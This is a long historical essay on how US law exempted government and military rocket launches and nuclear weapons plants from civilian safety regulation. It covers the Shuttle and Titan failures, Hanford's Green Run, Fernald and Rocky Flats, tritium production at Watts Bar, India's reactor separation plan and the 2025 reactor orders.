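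In August 1985, the range safety officer at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California destroyed an Air Force Titan 34D after a massive leak sent it tumbling. The reconnaissance satellite on board fell into the Pacific. Five months later, the Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart above Florida, and an Air Force range safety officer destroyed its two booster rockets, which were still flying. Neither the danger to people below nor the response depended on whether the rocket belonged to the military or NASA.

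The Titan case is a small counterexample to the idea that safety rules never affected work critical to the Cold War race. Spy satellites mattered a great deal to the rivalry with Moscow, and the Air Force was willing to destroy one to protect the public. However, it was enforcing its own rule, and it lost very little because the rocket was already out of control and would not have reached orbit.

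### Licences for private launches

The first private American launch took place in 1982, after an approval process that The Space Review calls convoluted and time-consuming. Two years later Congress replaced this process with a single licence from the Secretary of Transportation.

The *Commercial Space Launch Act* (1984) required any individual or company to have a licence to launch a rocket or run a launch site in the United States. American citizens and companies also needed one to launch from abroad. The Act covered both suborbital and orbital rockets. The Secretary of Transportation had 180 days to decide on an application and had to consult the Secretary of Defense on anything that affected national security.

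Licensed companies had to buy liability insurance and admit government observers to their launch sites and their contractors' factories. If a licensed launch endangered the public, property, national security or foreign policy, the Secretary could stop it at once, and the order stayed in force while the company appealed. The Secretary could also block a dangerous payload that no other federal law covered. Companies could be fined up to $100,000 for each violation, and each day a violation continued counted as a separate violation.

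Congress gave the Secretary considerable powers but wanted only "stable, minimal, and appropriate" guidelines. It told the Secretary to promote private launches as well as license them. The Atomic Energy Commission had held much the same double role until Congress broke it up.

Section 21(c) excluded any launch "carried out by the United States on behalf of the United States". This exempted NASA as well as the armed forces, so the law distinguished private launches from government ones rather than civilian from military. The Shuttle needed no licence, even though it belonged to a civilian agency. The Secretary could not have grounded it, because his emergency powers applied only to licensed launches.

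The same type of rocket could therefore need a licence for one flight and be exempt for the next. Section 15 shows that Congress expected this, because it told the Secretary to help companies buy or lease rockets the government no longer needed and pay to use its launch services. The Congressional Budget Office's *Setting Space Transportation Policy for the 1990s* (1986) also describes a plan for private firms to launch from rented government sites. Lawmakers applied the rule to launches and based the exemption on who carried them out, so they did not need to find a technical difference between civilian and military rockets.

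The Act is a rather weak precedent for strict rules during a race. Its licensing rules took effect only in 1985, and there was hardly any private launch industry for them to slow down. Congress gave no reason for the exclusion. Lawmakers are unlikely to have needed the exclusion to make the rules tolerable, because so little depended on private rockets and the Secretary of Defense already had a say in any licence that affected national security.

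### Why the military moved to the Shuttle

With the Shuttle, civilian and military users came to depend on one vehicle. NASA designed it as a reusable spacecraft to follow the Moon landings. Because a reusable vehicle is expensive to develop, it saves money only if it flies often. According to Lieutenant Colonel Steven Duttry's *Access to Space* (1993), NASA's forecasts grew until, in 1973, it predicted 779 flights over about thirteen years, or roughly sixty a year. The entire country had launched 33 rockets in 1972. NASA could not come near its forecast without carrying military satellites.

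The armed forces were not especially eager about the Shuttle. In 1971 Robert Seamans, the Secretary of the Air Force, told the Senate that he could not call it an essential military requirement, but that if it worked as promised, the Defense Department would use it for nearly all its satellites. In the same hearings the astronomer Thomas Gold warned that a technical fault could stop the whole space programme, "military and civilian, for long periods of time", and he wanted the military to keep its own rockets. NASA replied that the matter was largely outside his competence as a space scientist.

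The fullest account of what happened next is *Assured Access: "The Bureaucratic Space War"* by Pete Aldridge, who ran the Air Force's campaign for backup rockets and so was not neutral. He writes that NASA promised Shuttle launches at about a third of the cost of ordinary rockets. Pentagon leaders also believed that Congress would pay for the Shuttle only if national security depended on it. In 1978 President Carter made the Shuttle the only means of launching American satellites, and the government planned to stop making the older rockets once the Shuttle was flying reliably.

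The move soon became hard to reverse. NASA charged for each satellite by the length of cargo bay it occupied, so designers made satellites short and wide. Many became too large or too heavy for their previous rockets. The Defense Department also spent heavily on a second Shuttle launch site at Vandenberg. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found in *DOD Participation in the Space Transportation System* that the department's costs had grown from about $1.2 billion to $2.8 billion.

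By 1983 the Air Force had lost confidence in the plan. Aldridge recalls that preparing a Shuttle for its next flight took about 60 days, not the seven NASA had promised. NASA had four Shuttles instead of five and could make at most 24 flights a year. Its deputy administrator admitted in an internal memo that the agency had inflated its forecasts to make each flight look cheaper.

That December the Air Force showed the Joint Chiefs of Staff a comparison of American and Soviet launch capabilities. A month later Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger told President Reagan that relying on the Shuttle alone had been a "serious mistake". His department called this reliance "an unacceptable national security risk" in its new launch strategy, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Assuring Access to Space*.

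NASA fought the plan for a year because losing its best customer would raise the cost of every other flight. In February 1985 the two sides agreed that the Air Force would buy ten large rockets and launch two a year from 1988. In return, the Defense Department promised to use a third of the Shuttle's flights for the next ten years. In Aldridge's account, the military worried about breakdowns, delays and cost. He does not mention regulation, and the Shuttle had no outside regulator because it was exempt from licensing.

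### The grounding after Challenger

*Challenger* exploded 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. A presidential commission blamed faulty seals in a booster rocket. NASA redesigned the joint and did not fly the shuttle again until 29 September 1988.

The Air Force's first new rocket was still years from flying, and its older ones were failing too. In April 1986 a second Titan 34D exploded seconds after leaving the pad, and in May a NASA Delta failed. Officials grounded all these rockets while they looked for the causes. The Congressional Budget Office concluded that the United States would have virtually no launch capacity until 1989.

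According to *Assured Access*, the Air Force estimated that the delays would affect as many as 25 payloads and that it could not clear the backlog before 1992. Duttry reports a larger backlog, equal to 24 full Shuttle flights by 1990, but this includes NASA and commercial payloads. On the civilian side, NASA had to store the Hubble Space Telescope for about two and a half years at $7 million a month and delay missions to Jupiter, Venus and the Sun.

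The Global Positioning System (GPS), a set of satellites that troops use to find their position, was one of the worst-affected military programmes. Its first operational satellite was due to launch in February 1987, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Coming Back In Space* (1987), but did not go up until early 1989. The Air Force had planned to launch 28 GPS satellites on the Shuttle but cut this to 8, according to GAO's *Satellite Acquisition* (1987). It also had to store new communications satellites as they came off the production line.

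The harm could have been much worse, but many satellites already in orbit outlasted their design lives, including the communications satellites that the stored ones were meant to replace. Even so, the United States had lost its margin for error in a race that its officials took very seriously. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Recovery in Space*, Aldridge concedes that the Soviet Union had a "robust and resilient" launch capability that the United States then lacked.

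No regulator ordered any of this. The military remained exempt from licensing throughout, but the exemption didn't help because the problem was in the booster itself. If the Secretary of Transportation had suspended a private company's launches because its insurance had lapsed, the Air Force could have kept flying the same type of rocket. If he had suspended them because of a dangerous fault, the Air Force could still legally have flown, but its rockets would have had the same fault and it would have been risking its own satellites. An exemption from a civilian safety rule is therefore worth most to the military when the rule has little to do with whether the rocket works.

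The grounding also shows that a country in a race can accept a long safety stop on equipment it badly needs. But this stop was easier to accept because everyone wanted the rockets fixed. An explosion could destroy a spy satellite as well as kill a crew, so the military had nothing to gain by flying before the repairs were done.

### Back to ordinary rockets

The Air Force acted quickly to end its dependence on the Shuttle. It raised its order for the big new rocket, which it renamed the Titan IV, from 10 to 23 and later to 41. It also bought two smaller types, the Delta II for GPS and the Atlas II for communications satellites. It moved 18 of the Shuttle's 36 scheduled military payloads to other rockets, and those that stayed got priority over NASA's own. In August 1986 Reagan ended NASA's business of launching private satellites.

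Duttry puts the cost of the Defense Department's recovery programme at $11.7 billion between 1986 and 1994. The department also lost the $3.1 billion it had spent on the Vandenberg launch site, which never launched a Shuttle. Separate rockets did not guarantee punctual launches either. GAO's *Space Launch* (1990) found that the cost of the Titan IV programme had grown by $1.9 billion in nineteen months and that the Air Force had postponed six of the ten launches it had planned for 1989 and 1990.

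The military had left the Shuttle, but it still shared rockets with civilian users. The Air Force chose the Delta II partly because it was the right size for commercial satellites, and the maker of the Atlas II designed versions for private customers. The new arrangement was safer mainly because it used several types of rocket, so a fault in one no longer stopped all launches.

The Air Force also bought the Delta II as a service, in which the manufacturer launched the rocket and handed over the satellite in orbit. This made the 1984 exclusion harder to apply, because the exclusion depended on who carried out the launch. The current U.S. Code keeps that test and exempts a launch that "the Government carries out for the Government".

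SpaceX's Falcon 9 is a current example of the same arrangement. The company uses it to launch commercial satellites under civilian licences, and the armed forces have certified it for military satellites. GAO's *National Security Space Launch* (2025) describes private companies launching both kinds of satellite from the same federal ranges. A serious fault in Falcon 9 would probably delay both civilian and military launches, as the Shuttle's did, regardless of any legal exemptions. But the Defense Department also buys launches from SpaceX's competitors, so it could use their rockets if they had room for its satellites.

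## Strict civilian regulation and the record of the exempt weapons plants, 1974 to 1992

Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in the *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*, after the Commission had spent twenty years both licensing power stations and making nuclear weapons. Its licensing staff became a separate agency with no role in promoting reactors. The weapons plants went to another new agency, which set and enforced most of its own safety rules, as the Commission had. Over the next eighteen years, the civilian rules became much stricter, and the public slowly learned what the weapons plants had released into the environment.

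### What Congress split in 1974

The new regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), had five members. No more than three could belong to the same party, and the President could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The NRC had its own research office so that it could check the safety claims it received. It also published its safety evaluations and environmental reviews, as Ponangi and Lutz point out. Congress also required any director or responsible officer of a nuclear company who learned of a dangerous defect to tell the NRC immediately, and those who knowingly failed to do so faced a civil penalty.

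Almost everything else went to the Energy Research and Development Administration, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. The Administration took over the Division of Military Application, which managed weapons work, and Naval Reactors, which was responsible for the reactors in submarines and warships. The head of Military Application had to be a serving general or admiral. The Administrator had one assistant for national security and another for environment and safety, so the Administrator settled any conflict between the two. Congress added in three clauses that the NRC's powers did not limit the Administration's responsibility for safety and security at its facilities.

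The few exceptions were some stores of highly radioactive waste and the Administration's demonstration reactors, which needed an NRC licence if they supplied a utility's grid or tested a design for commercial use. None of these exceptions covered a plant that made plutonium or warheads. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argued that the Administration needed NRC licences for its waste facilities, but a federal court ruled against the group on those claims, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Energy Research & Dev. Admin* (1978).

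The Senate Committee on Government Operations intended the bill to bring together the government's scattered energy research and to improve the regulation of nuclear power. Congress could do both without changing how the weapons plants worked.

### Civilian rules after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania, letting cooling water escape from one of its reactors. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the reactor's core melted, although little radioactivity escaped. The NRC issued no new operating licences for almost a year while it worked out what to change.

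The light for the stuck valve had shown only that the system had sent a signal to close it, so the NRC required companies to install instruments that showed whether such valves were actually open or closed. It also required them to have someone with engineering training on every shift to advise the operators during an accident. A June 1980 law required the NRC to set up an "instantaneous and uninterrupted" voice link with every licensed power reactor.

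The emergency planning rule had larger consequences. A company could not run a new reactor at full power unless the NRC was satisfied that people within about ten miles could be protected in an accident. Protecting them normally required the help of local officials. On Long Island, a utility spent more than $5 billion on the Shoreham nuclear power station, but Suffolk County and New York State refused to help plan an evacuation because they did not believe one could work. In 1989 the company agreed to close Shoreham, which had never operated commercially.

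The United States imposed these expensive rules on its nuclear companies while relations with Moscow were getting worse. Soviet troops entered Afghanistan nine months after the accident, and Shoreham's owners were fighting for a licence during Reagan's military build-up.

### The Green Run at Hanford

To extract plutonium, workers at Hanford dissolved used reactor fuel in acid. This released iodine-131, a radioactive gas that collects in the thyroid. Half of any quantity of iodine-131 decays every eight days, so the simplest precaution was to wait before dissolving the fuel. A quarter of the original iodine remains after 16 days, and about one part in 2,400 after 90 days.

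In December 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission and the Air Force deliberately skipped most of the cooling period. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb that August, and the Air Force wanted to practise detecting plutonium plants from the gases they gave off. Operators dissolved fuel that had cooled for only 16 days, so it contained about 600 times as much iodine as it would have after 90 days. They also did not run the scrubbers that normally removed about nine-tenths of the iodine from the exhaust.

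The experiment, known as the Green Run, released about 7,800 curies of iodine, roughly twice what its planners had predicted. A curie is 37 billion atomic decays per second. GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993) explains that a later calculation raised the estimated release to about 11,000 curies. For comparison, Mental Floss's *Green Run* puts the release from Three Mile Island at roughly 17 curies.

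The wind shifted and brought the gas down over populated areas. Some animals' thyroids contained up to 80 times Hanford's limit. There were no legal limits on such emissions in 1949, so the experiment broke only the site's own standards. Nobody warned the people living nearby, and the government kept the release secret until 1986.

ACHRE, a 1990s presidential committee on human radiation experiments, concluded that the Green Run had quite limited effects on public health. Hanford had already released far more iodine, nearly 685,000 curies between 1944 and 1947, much of it in the rush to build the first bombs. That was more than nine-tenths of the 739,000 curies that the National Park Service (2023) gives as the total up to 1972.

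Hanford had become much cleaner by the time of the Green Run. After the Atomic Energy Commission took over in 1947, its safety advisers said that wartime risks were no longer justified. By 1949 daily iodine emissions were a thousandth of their wartime peak. The exempt programme made this improvement without an outside regulator, at the start of the arms race. But it could set its precautions aside when the Air Force wanted a stronger source to measure, and nobody outside knew enough to object.

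Secrecy protected the weapons programme from embarrassment as well as from spies. In 1954 Hanford's manager warned that parts of the Columbia River might have to be closed to fishing because of contamination. Officials worried about the publicity, and that outsiders could use figures on the river to work out how much plutonium the site was making. According to ACHRE, they did not warn the public about contaminated fish until many years later.

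### Fernald, Rocky Flats and the cleanup bill

The plant at Fernald, near Cincinnati, turned uranium into metal for the reactors that produced plutonium. *Radiation Doses and Risk to Residents from FMPC Operations from 1951-1988* (Killough, Case and colleagues, 1998) estimates that the plant released 310,000 kilograms of uranium into the air and 99,000 kilograms into a river and a creek. Two silos of waste also gave off about 160,000 curies of radon, a radioactive gas.

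The Energy Department had previously estimated that no more than 555,000 pounds (about 252,000 kilograms) of uranium had been released into the air. *DOE Estimate of Ohio A-Plant Emissions Called Low* (Peterson, 1989) reported on a private analysis that claimed up to 3.1 million pounds of radioactive dust had escaped. The 1998 estimate was above the department's highest figure but less than a quarter of the private one.

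Killough and colleagues also estimated the risk from these releases to nine hypothetical residents. The most exposed was a woman who had lived about a mile from the plant for 38 years. Her extra risk of dying from cancer was about 1.3 per cent, on top of the ordinary American risk of about 20 per cent. The true figure could have been as low as 0.24 per cent or as high as 9.6 per cent. Most of the extra risk came from the radon.

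Rocky Flats, outside Denver, made plutonium cores for warheads. It had serious fires in 1957 and 1969, and drums of contaminated oil leaked into the ground for years. Wind carried some of the plutonium beyond the site.

The government is still paying for the cleanup. The Treasury Department's *Environmental and Disposal Liabilities* (2026) lists $538.6 billion of future cleanup costs for the Energy Department as of 30 September 2025, slightly less than a year earlier. The figure leaves out the cost of cleaning up sites for which no workable method exists, but includes some damage from civilian reactor research. The estimate is also quite uncertain. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Financial Statement Audit* reports that auditors accepted the department's accounts except for its cleanup estimates at four sites or offices, including Hanford and Savannah River.

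In November 2026, GAO's *Does Nuclear Waste Cleanup Really have a 'Not in My Backyard' Problem?* gave a higher forecast from the department, $641 billion to $840 billion for its 15 remaining sites over as much as 75 more years. By contrast, while a civilian power station is still running, its owner must set aside money to dismantle it.

### Courts and Congress narrow the exemption

Outsiders first gained real influence over the weapons plants through the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976, which required permits for handling hazardous waste. The act covered federal sites as well as companies, but it did not apply to nuclear work where it was "inconsistent" with the Atomic Energy Act. The Energy Department claimed that this exception exempted its weapons plants entirely, while the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) thought it excused them only from particular requirements.

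In February 1984 the Justice Department's *Application of the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act* (1984) sided with the EPA. A weapons plant had to follow each waste rule unless that rule would reveal secret data, prevent the plant from doing authorised work, or conflict with a need unique to nuclear production. However, a state could not use such a conflict to deny a permit and close a plant. Even the EPA agreed that the plants' operation could not depend on permission from state officials.

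Two months later, a court reached a similar conclusion in a case about Y-12, a plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that made parts for nuclear weapons. In *Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation, Inc. v. Hodel* (1984), Chief Judge Robert Taylor ruled that Y-12 had to obey the hazardous-waste law except for its nuclear waste. The plant had no permit to treat, store or dispose of hazardous waste. It was also breaking the Clean Water Act, because more than 200 pipes were discharging pollution into a creek without the necessary permit.

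Taylor nevertheless refused to fine the department or order it to stop. He reasoned that Y-12 was a "unique and essential element" of the country's nuclear defence and that the department had already begun to reduce the damage. He told the department to apply for permits "with all deliberate speed".

In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to oversee the weapons plants. Its five members can investigate a plant and recommend changes, and the Secretary of Energy must respond publicly. But the Secretary can reject the recommendations, and the Board cannot license, fine or shut down a plant. Congress left Naval Reactors outside the Board's authority.

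The department found law enforcement much harder to ignore. On 6 June 1989, agents from the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the EPA raided Rocky Flats to look for evidence of environmental crimes. The department stopped plutonium work there later that year, and full production never resumed. Private groups also used the waste law against the plant, as in *Sierra Club v. U.S. Dept. of Energy* (1991). In 1992 Rockwell International, the contractor that had run Rocky Flats, pleaded guilty to ten environmental crimes and agreed to pay $18.5 million.

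The states still could not punish the department itself. In April 1992 the Supreme Court ruled, in a case about Fernald, that a state could not fine a federal agency for past violations of the waste or water laws. Congress responded that October, ten months after the Soviet Union ceased to exist, with the Federal Facility Compliance Act, which let states fine federal sites for breaking the hazardous-waste law.

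### What remained exempt

Most of these changes concerned chemical waste. The Energy Department still needed no NRC licence to make plutonium or assemble warheads, and it kept control over radioactive material. The 1992 Act did not address fines under the Clean Water Act. According to GAO, the Superfund law, which governs the cleanup of old dumps, had no special exception for nuclear work. But it mainly helps after contamination has happened.

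The remaining division causes trouble because chemicals and radioactive material are often in the same tank. Hanford has 54 million gallons of such waste, and the department and Washington State disagree about which rules apply to it. In GAO's *Nuclear Waste*, experts complain that some states have gone beyond their authority over chemicals and added billions of dollars to cleanup costs. A second regulator can indeed slow work down without making it safer, but a delay in cleaning up Hanford does not help a rival country.

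### Evidence that the exemption helped

The weapons plants had more freedom than civilian ones. In the 1980s a county on Long Island helped keep a finished power station closed, while Tennessee could not get Y-12 fined for discharging pollution without a permit. Taylor explained in his ruling that he went easier on Y-12 partly because of its importance to nuclear defence.

The Energy Department's resistance to the hazardous-waste law also had something to do with the arms race, although any agency might prefer to regulate itself. One of the department's arguments for total exemption was that state officials would gain access to secret information.

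This history is good evidence that the exemption protected the weapons plants from outside rules. It is much weaker evidence that the exemption helped make strict civilian rules acceptable. That would be true only if officials were willing to tighten the rules for companies only because the weapons plants were exempt.

If the weapons plants had needed NRC licences, the NRC might have been more cautious about pausing licensing. A pause like the one after Three Mile Island could have delayed a new production reactor, and the Pentagon would probably have objected. This is a guess about what officials would have done, and the reasons Congress gave for the 1974 reorganisation do not support it.

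### Strict limits on military work

The record of Naval Reactors suggests that the arms race did not require loose safety rules. The programme was exempt from civilian licensing, and its submarines carried nuclear missiles. Yet Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran it for more than thirty years, was famous for his demanding standards. He personally interviewed officers who wanted to join, and he held contractors to strict rules on design and quality. The Navy says that it has never had a reactor accident.

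The Navy had strong reasons to be careful. Sailors slept a short distance from the reactor, an accident could disable a submarine, and foreign ports might then refuse to admit nuclear ships. At Fernald, the people who breathed the radon lived outside the fence, and the plant could keep making uranium metal anyway. Officials were much more likely to be strict when an accident would damage their own mission, as NASA and the Air Force were when they grounded their rockets in 1986, so an outside regulator matters most when the harm falls on other people.

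In 1963 the United States agreed with the Soviet Union and Britain to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Public fear of radioactive fallout was one of the main reasons for the treaty. Governments could therefore restrict weapons work for the sake of public health, even when that work was critical to the arms race.

The treaty is less useful as a reply to the race argument, because that argument is about rules that bind only one side, and the Soviet Union had to stop the same tests. The treaty also let both countries keep testing underground, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before.

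The closure of the government's production reactors is a better example because the Soviet Union did not have to close anything in return. Hanford's N Reactor made plutonium for weapons, and the government sold its heat to produce electricity. The reactor shared some features with the one that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986, and the Energy Department shut it down for safety improvements in January 1987. A year later the department decided not to restart it. The last reactors at Savannah River in South Carolina, which also made material for weapons, had closed by August 1988 amid safety concerns.

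One obvious objection is that the country no longer needed the reactors. In 1988 Energy Secretary John Herrington told Congress that the United States was "awash in plutonium". Plutonium-239 lasts for thousands of years, and the government could reuse what it recovered from old warheads, so it gave up fairly little by closing N Reactor for safety. Closing a production reactor would have been much harder in 1950, when the government was still building up its arsenal.

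This reply is weaker for Savannah River, which was the country's source of new tritium. Tritium is a radioactive form of hydrogen that makes warheads more powerful. Half of it decays in 12.3 years, so a stock shrinks by about 5.5 per cent a year. Between August 1988 and the end of the Soviet Union in December 1991, the American stock would have lost about 17 per cent of its tritium. The government could replace this loss with tritium from retired warheads, but only while the arsenal was shrinking.

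The United States thus had no source of an essential weapons material for the last three years of the Cold War. This is evidence that safety sometimes came before the arms race. But the Energy Department decided on the closures itself, without an order from a civilian regulator, when relations with Moscow were improving and it had a reserve of the material to draw on.

### Other explanations for strict civilian rules

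Accidents explain much of the timing. The emergency planning rules came soon after Three Mile Island and addressed weaknesses the accident had exposed. But Army reactors still did not need civilian licences even after one exploded in Idaho in 1961 and killed its three operators. The public also knew much less about what went wrong in the weapons programme. A release like the Green Run could hardly create pressure for new rules while it was secret.

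In 1971 a federal court ruled in a case about the Calvert Cliffs power station in Maryland that the Atomic Energy Commission had not properly considered the environmental effects of the reactors it licensed. The Commission had to rewrite its procedures, and licensing slowed. Neighbours of a weapons plant had no licence to challenge in court, and had to wait for general environmental laws to give them other grounds to sue.

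Public opposition made strict rules for civilian plants politically attractive. Local officials opposed the Shoreham nuclear plant because their voters did. Many people living near weapons plants worked at them, and because of secrecy the rest had little to campaign about until the 1980s. The weapons plants' exemption probably contributed to the weaker opposition there, since licensing would have forced them to publish more.

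Strict civilian rules were possible during the arms race, probably because power stations had little military value. The government made its plutonium in its own reactors, so when American utilities cancelled dozens of planned power reactors in the 1970s and 1980s, this did not reduce the number of warheads. A senator who wanted to beat the Soviet Union therefore had little reason to oppose requiring an evacuation plan for Long Island, regardless of how the law treated weapons plants.

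Just Security's *Nuclear-Powered AI* cites this history in arguing against the current loosening of reactor rules. It says that competition with the Soviet Union did not require the United States to give up independent regulation. This is true of power stations, but weapons work, on which the competition most depended, had no independent regulator for most of the Cold War.

The environmental laws applied to companies and weapons plants alike, so they offer a way to separate the effect of the legal exemption from the effect of power stations' low military value. The Clean Water Act had no exception for atomic energy, and the Energy Department accepted that the act covered Y-12. Congress did not have to weaken the law for everyone else, because the President could exempt a federal site when the country's interests required it, and the EPA and the Energy Department usually settled their disagreements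 by negotiation. The President had a similar power under the hazardous-waste law, but Taylor noted that the department had apparently never requested an exemption.

A strict law could therefore cover both civilian work and work critical to the arms race if it allowed exemptions in emergencies. But those 200 pipes were still emptying into the creek twelve years after Congress passed the Clean Water Act. The government had avoided a conflict between the law and the arms race partly by not enforcing the law.

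## Crossings between civilian and defence nuclear work, 1982 to 2026

By the early 1980s, American utilities had run licensed reactors for more than twenty years, but no law stopped the government from making bombs with the plutonium in their spent fuel. Congress then banned this. Later governments kept the ban but mixed civilian and defence work in other ways. A licensed power station in Tennessee now makes a gas for nuclear warheads. Since 2025, the Energy Department has also used its exemption from civilian licensing to approve private companies' reactors.

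### The 1982 amendment

The U.S. government had once wanted the plutonium produced in utilities' reactors, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let officials guarantee a price for it. In 1964 Congress capped that price at the plutonium's value as reactor fuel and limited the guarantee to deliveries before 1971, according to notes in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*. No American commercial power reactor had made weapons material since the mid-1960s, but this was only a custom. The Reagan administration planned to build many more warheads, and its Energy Department began to consider extracting plutonium for them from spent fuel.

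Senators Gary Hart, a Democrat, and Alan Simpson, a Republican, proposed a ban on the military use of waste from nuclear power stations, as an amendment to a bill funding the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, supported the ban in its *1982 Scorecard Vote*, arguing that military use would give the nuclear industry another subsidy and a national-security rationale, and would require trucks to carry the waste to bomb plants. At a U.S. Senate hearing on a nuclear waste bill with a similar ban, the committee heard that this was "a very controversial issue". Even so, the Senate adopted the amendment by 88 votes to 9 on 30 March 1982 (Voteview, *97th Congress > Senate > Vote 561*).

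The ban became law in January 1983. It forbids anyone, including any part of the government, to use special nuclear material from a licensed reactor "for nuclear explosive purposes". Senators of both parties strengthened the separation during a tense period of the arms race, but they gave up little because the government had its own production reactors.

### Why warheads need tritium

The ban covers plutonium and enriched uranium but not tritium, the radioactive hydrogen in American warheads.

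According to Rowberg (2001), in *The Department of Energy's Tritium Production Program*, a typical thermonuclear weapon has two stages, and the first sets off a much larger explosion in the second. Tritium gas in the first stage fuses with deuterium, another form of hydrogen, and releases a burst of neutrons. The neutrons split more of the plutonium or uranium, which makes the first stage more powerful and better able to set off the second.

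After the Savannah River reactors closed in 1988, the government recycled tritium from retired warheads. Officials calculated that they would need a new source by 2005 if the arsenal stayed at the level of the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty. They wanted about 3 kilograms a year to replace what a stock of about 55 kilograms would lose to decay.

The Energy Department at first rejected commercial reactors as a long-term source of tritium. According to a Federal Register notice from December 1995, a draft study had ruled them out because of concerns about using civilian reactors for military purposes. After some commenters disagreed, the department decided to look into buying a commercial reactor, or paying to use one, while also designing a particle accelerator that could make tritium. The reactor option might cost as little as $613 million over seven years, compared with at least $3.4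 billion for the accelerator.

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency that sells electricity, made the only suitable bid. In December 1998 Energy Secretary Bill Richardson chose its Watts Bar and Sequoyah power stations. Nuclear Engineering International called the decision highly controversial because it appeared to bend a 53-year-old policy against mixing nuclear power with weapons. The policy was newer and looser than that, since the government had offered to buy utilities' plutonium in the 1950s.

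### How Watts Bar makes it

A power reactor with fresh fuel produces more neutrons than it needs, so operators insert rods that absorb some of them. At Watts Bar, TVA replaces some of these rods with ones containing lithium. When a neutron hits a lithium atom, the atom splits into tritium and helium. The reactor generates electricity as usual while this happens. About 18 months later, when the reactor stops for refuelling, workers remove the lithium rods and send them to Savannah River, where the Energy Department extracts the tritium.

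In the first test, from 1997 to 1999, 32 rods produced 29 grams of tritium, a little under a gram each. None of it went into a weapon. According to TVA's *Amended Record of Decision for the Production of Tritium* (2024), each of the two reactors at Watts Bar may now hold 2,496 rods. If each rod yielded as much as the test rods did, two full loads would produce about 4.5 kilograms every 18 months, or 3 kilograms a year.

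### How officials squared this with separation

In 1998 the Energy Department consulted other agencies, including the Defense and State Departments and the NRC, on whether making tritium for weapons in civilian reactors would undermine American efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The department's *Interagency Review of the Nonproliferation Implications of Alternative Tritium Production Technologies* (1998) acknowledges that separation had been useful because it kept the power industry clear of any direct connection with bombs, which helped the industry grow and made nuclear trade with other countries easier.

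However, officials concluded that the separation "has never been absolute". The government's enrichment plants had supplied uranium for both reactors and bombs for decades, and TVA's power stations had provided electricity for enriching weapons uranium. Savannah River's production reactors had made plutonium-238 for NASA. The Energy Department had sold tritium from its weapons reactors to civilian customers until the early 1990s.

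Officials also pointed out that no law or treaty forbade the plan. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) confirmed that the reactors could stay on its list of American sites eligible for nuclear safeguards, the inspections that check whether material has gone to weapons. Its inspectors do not monitor tritium. As precautions, the review recommended keeping the reactors on that list, fuelling them only with American uranium free of any peaceful-use promise, and having Energy Department staff do the tritium work.

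The most important argument was about ownership. The government owns TVA, so officials could describe Watts Bar as another government plant with two uses. But the plant sells electricity like any utility and needs a civilian licence, and the department itself called it a commercial reactor in its programme. The House had passed Representative Edward Markey's proposal to ban making tritium for weapons in commercial reactors, but Congress approved the TVA plan in 1999.

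Officials took explicit promises more seriously. The same review advised against making tritium in a plutonium-fuelled test reactor at Hanford, because President Clinton had promised never to use most of the available plutonium in nuclear weapons again.

### A civilian regulator with power over weapons material

The NRC regulates Watts Bar, so TVA needs its permission to change the number of tritium rods. The NRC (2002) first allowed full-scale production in September 2002. It authorised increases in 2016 and 2024, and production at the second reactor in 2019. The Energy Department controls the extraction plant, so production of this weapons material starts at a licensed plant and continues at an exempt one.

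This can delay the government by about a year. For the latest increase, TVA applied in March 2023 to raise the limit from 1,792 rods per reactor, and the NRC agreed in April 2024. SRS Watch, a group that campaigns on the Savannah River site, objected that the change violated the norm against making weapons materials in commercial reactors.

Watts Bar is an exception to the rule that civilian regulators have no power over work essential to the arsenal, but a minor one, because the NRC has granted these requests and the government could plan years ahead. Tritium decays slowly enough that a thirteen-month wait is not an emergency. The arrangement also began after the Cold War, when the United States was not trying to build warheads faster than a rival.

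### India's list of reactors

India had to divide an entire nuclear programme at once. A single government department ran its power stations and supplied its weapons. India's first bomb, tested in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had provided for peaceful use. Most foreign suppliers then stopped selling India nuclear fuel and equipment. In July 2005 the United States offered to help reopen that trade if India separated its civilian and military facilities and let the IAEA inspect the civilian ones.

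The Indian government published its separation plan in 2006. India then had 22 power reactors running or under construction, not counting its fast breeders. The government put 14 of the 22 on the civilian list, to come under inspection by 2014, and left the other eight and the breeders off it.

Indian officials decided whether to class each facility as civilian by considering what it did, where it was, and how much its material mattered to national security. They could leave a plant that did no military work off the civilian list if it belonged to a larger site of strategic importance. India also kept the right to decide whether future reactors would be civilian.

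A reactor's technology did not determine whether it went on the list. All eight reactors left off the list were heavy-water reactors, but so were ten of the 14 on it. At Tarapur, on the coast north of Mumbai, only the two older of the four reactors went on the list.

The main objection was that India could import uranium for the 14 listed reactors and save its own scarce uranium for bombs. Even perfect inspections would not prevent this, because none of the imported uranium would have to move to the military side. Supporters replied that India already had nuclear weapons and that inspectors would see far more of its programme than before. Both arguments are sound. Even if a list of facilities stops material from moving between the civilian and military sides, help for one side can still free resources for the other.

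### The orders of May 2025

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed three orders that widened the use of the American exemptions. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 had required an NRC licence for government demonstration reactors that tested a design for commercial use. In Executive Order 14301, *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump declared that advanced reactors were still at the research stage, so the Energy Department could authorise them itself if it had enough control over them and they did not produce commercial electricity.

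Trump ordered the Energy Secretary to approve at least three reactors outside the national laboratories, with the goal of starting a chain reaction in each by 4 July 2026. The order relies partly on the 1954 exemption that covered contractors in the bomb plants.

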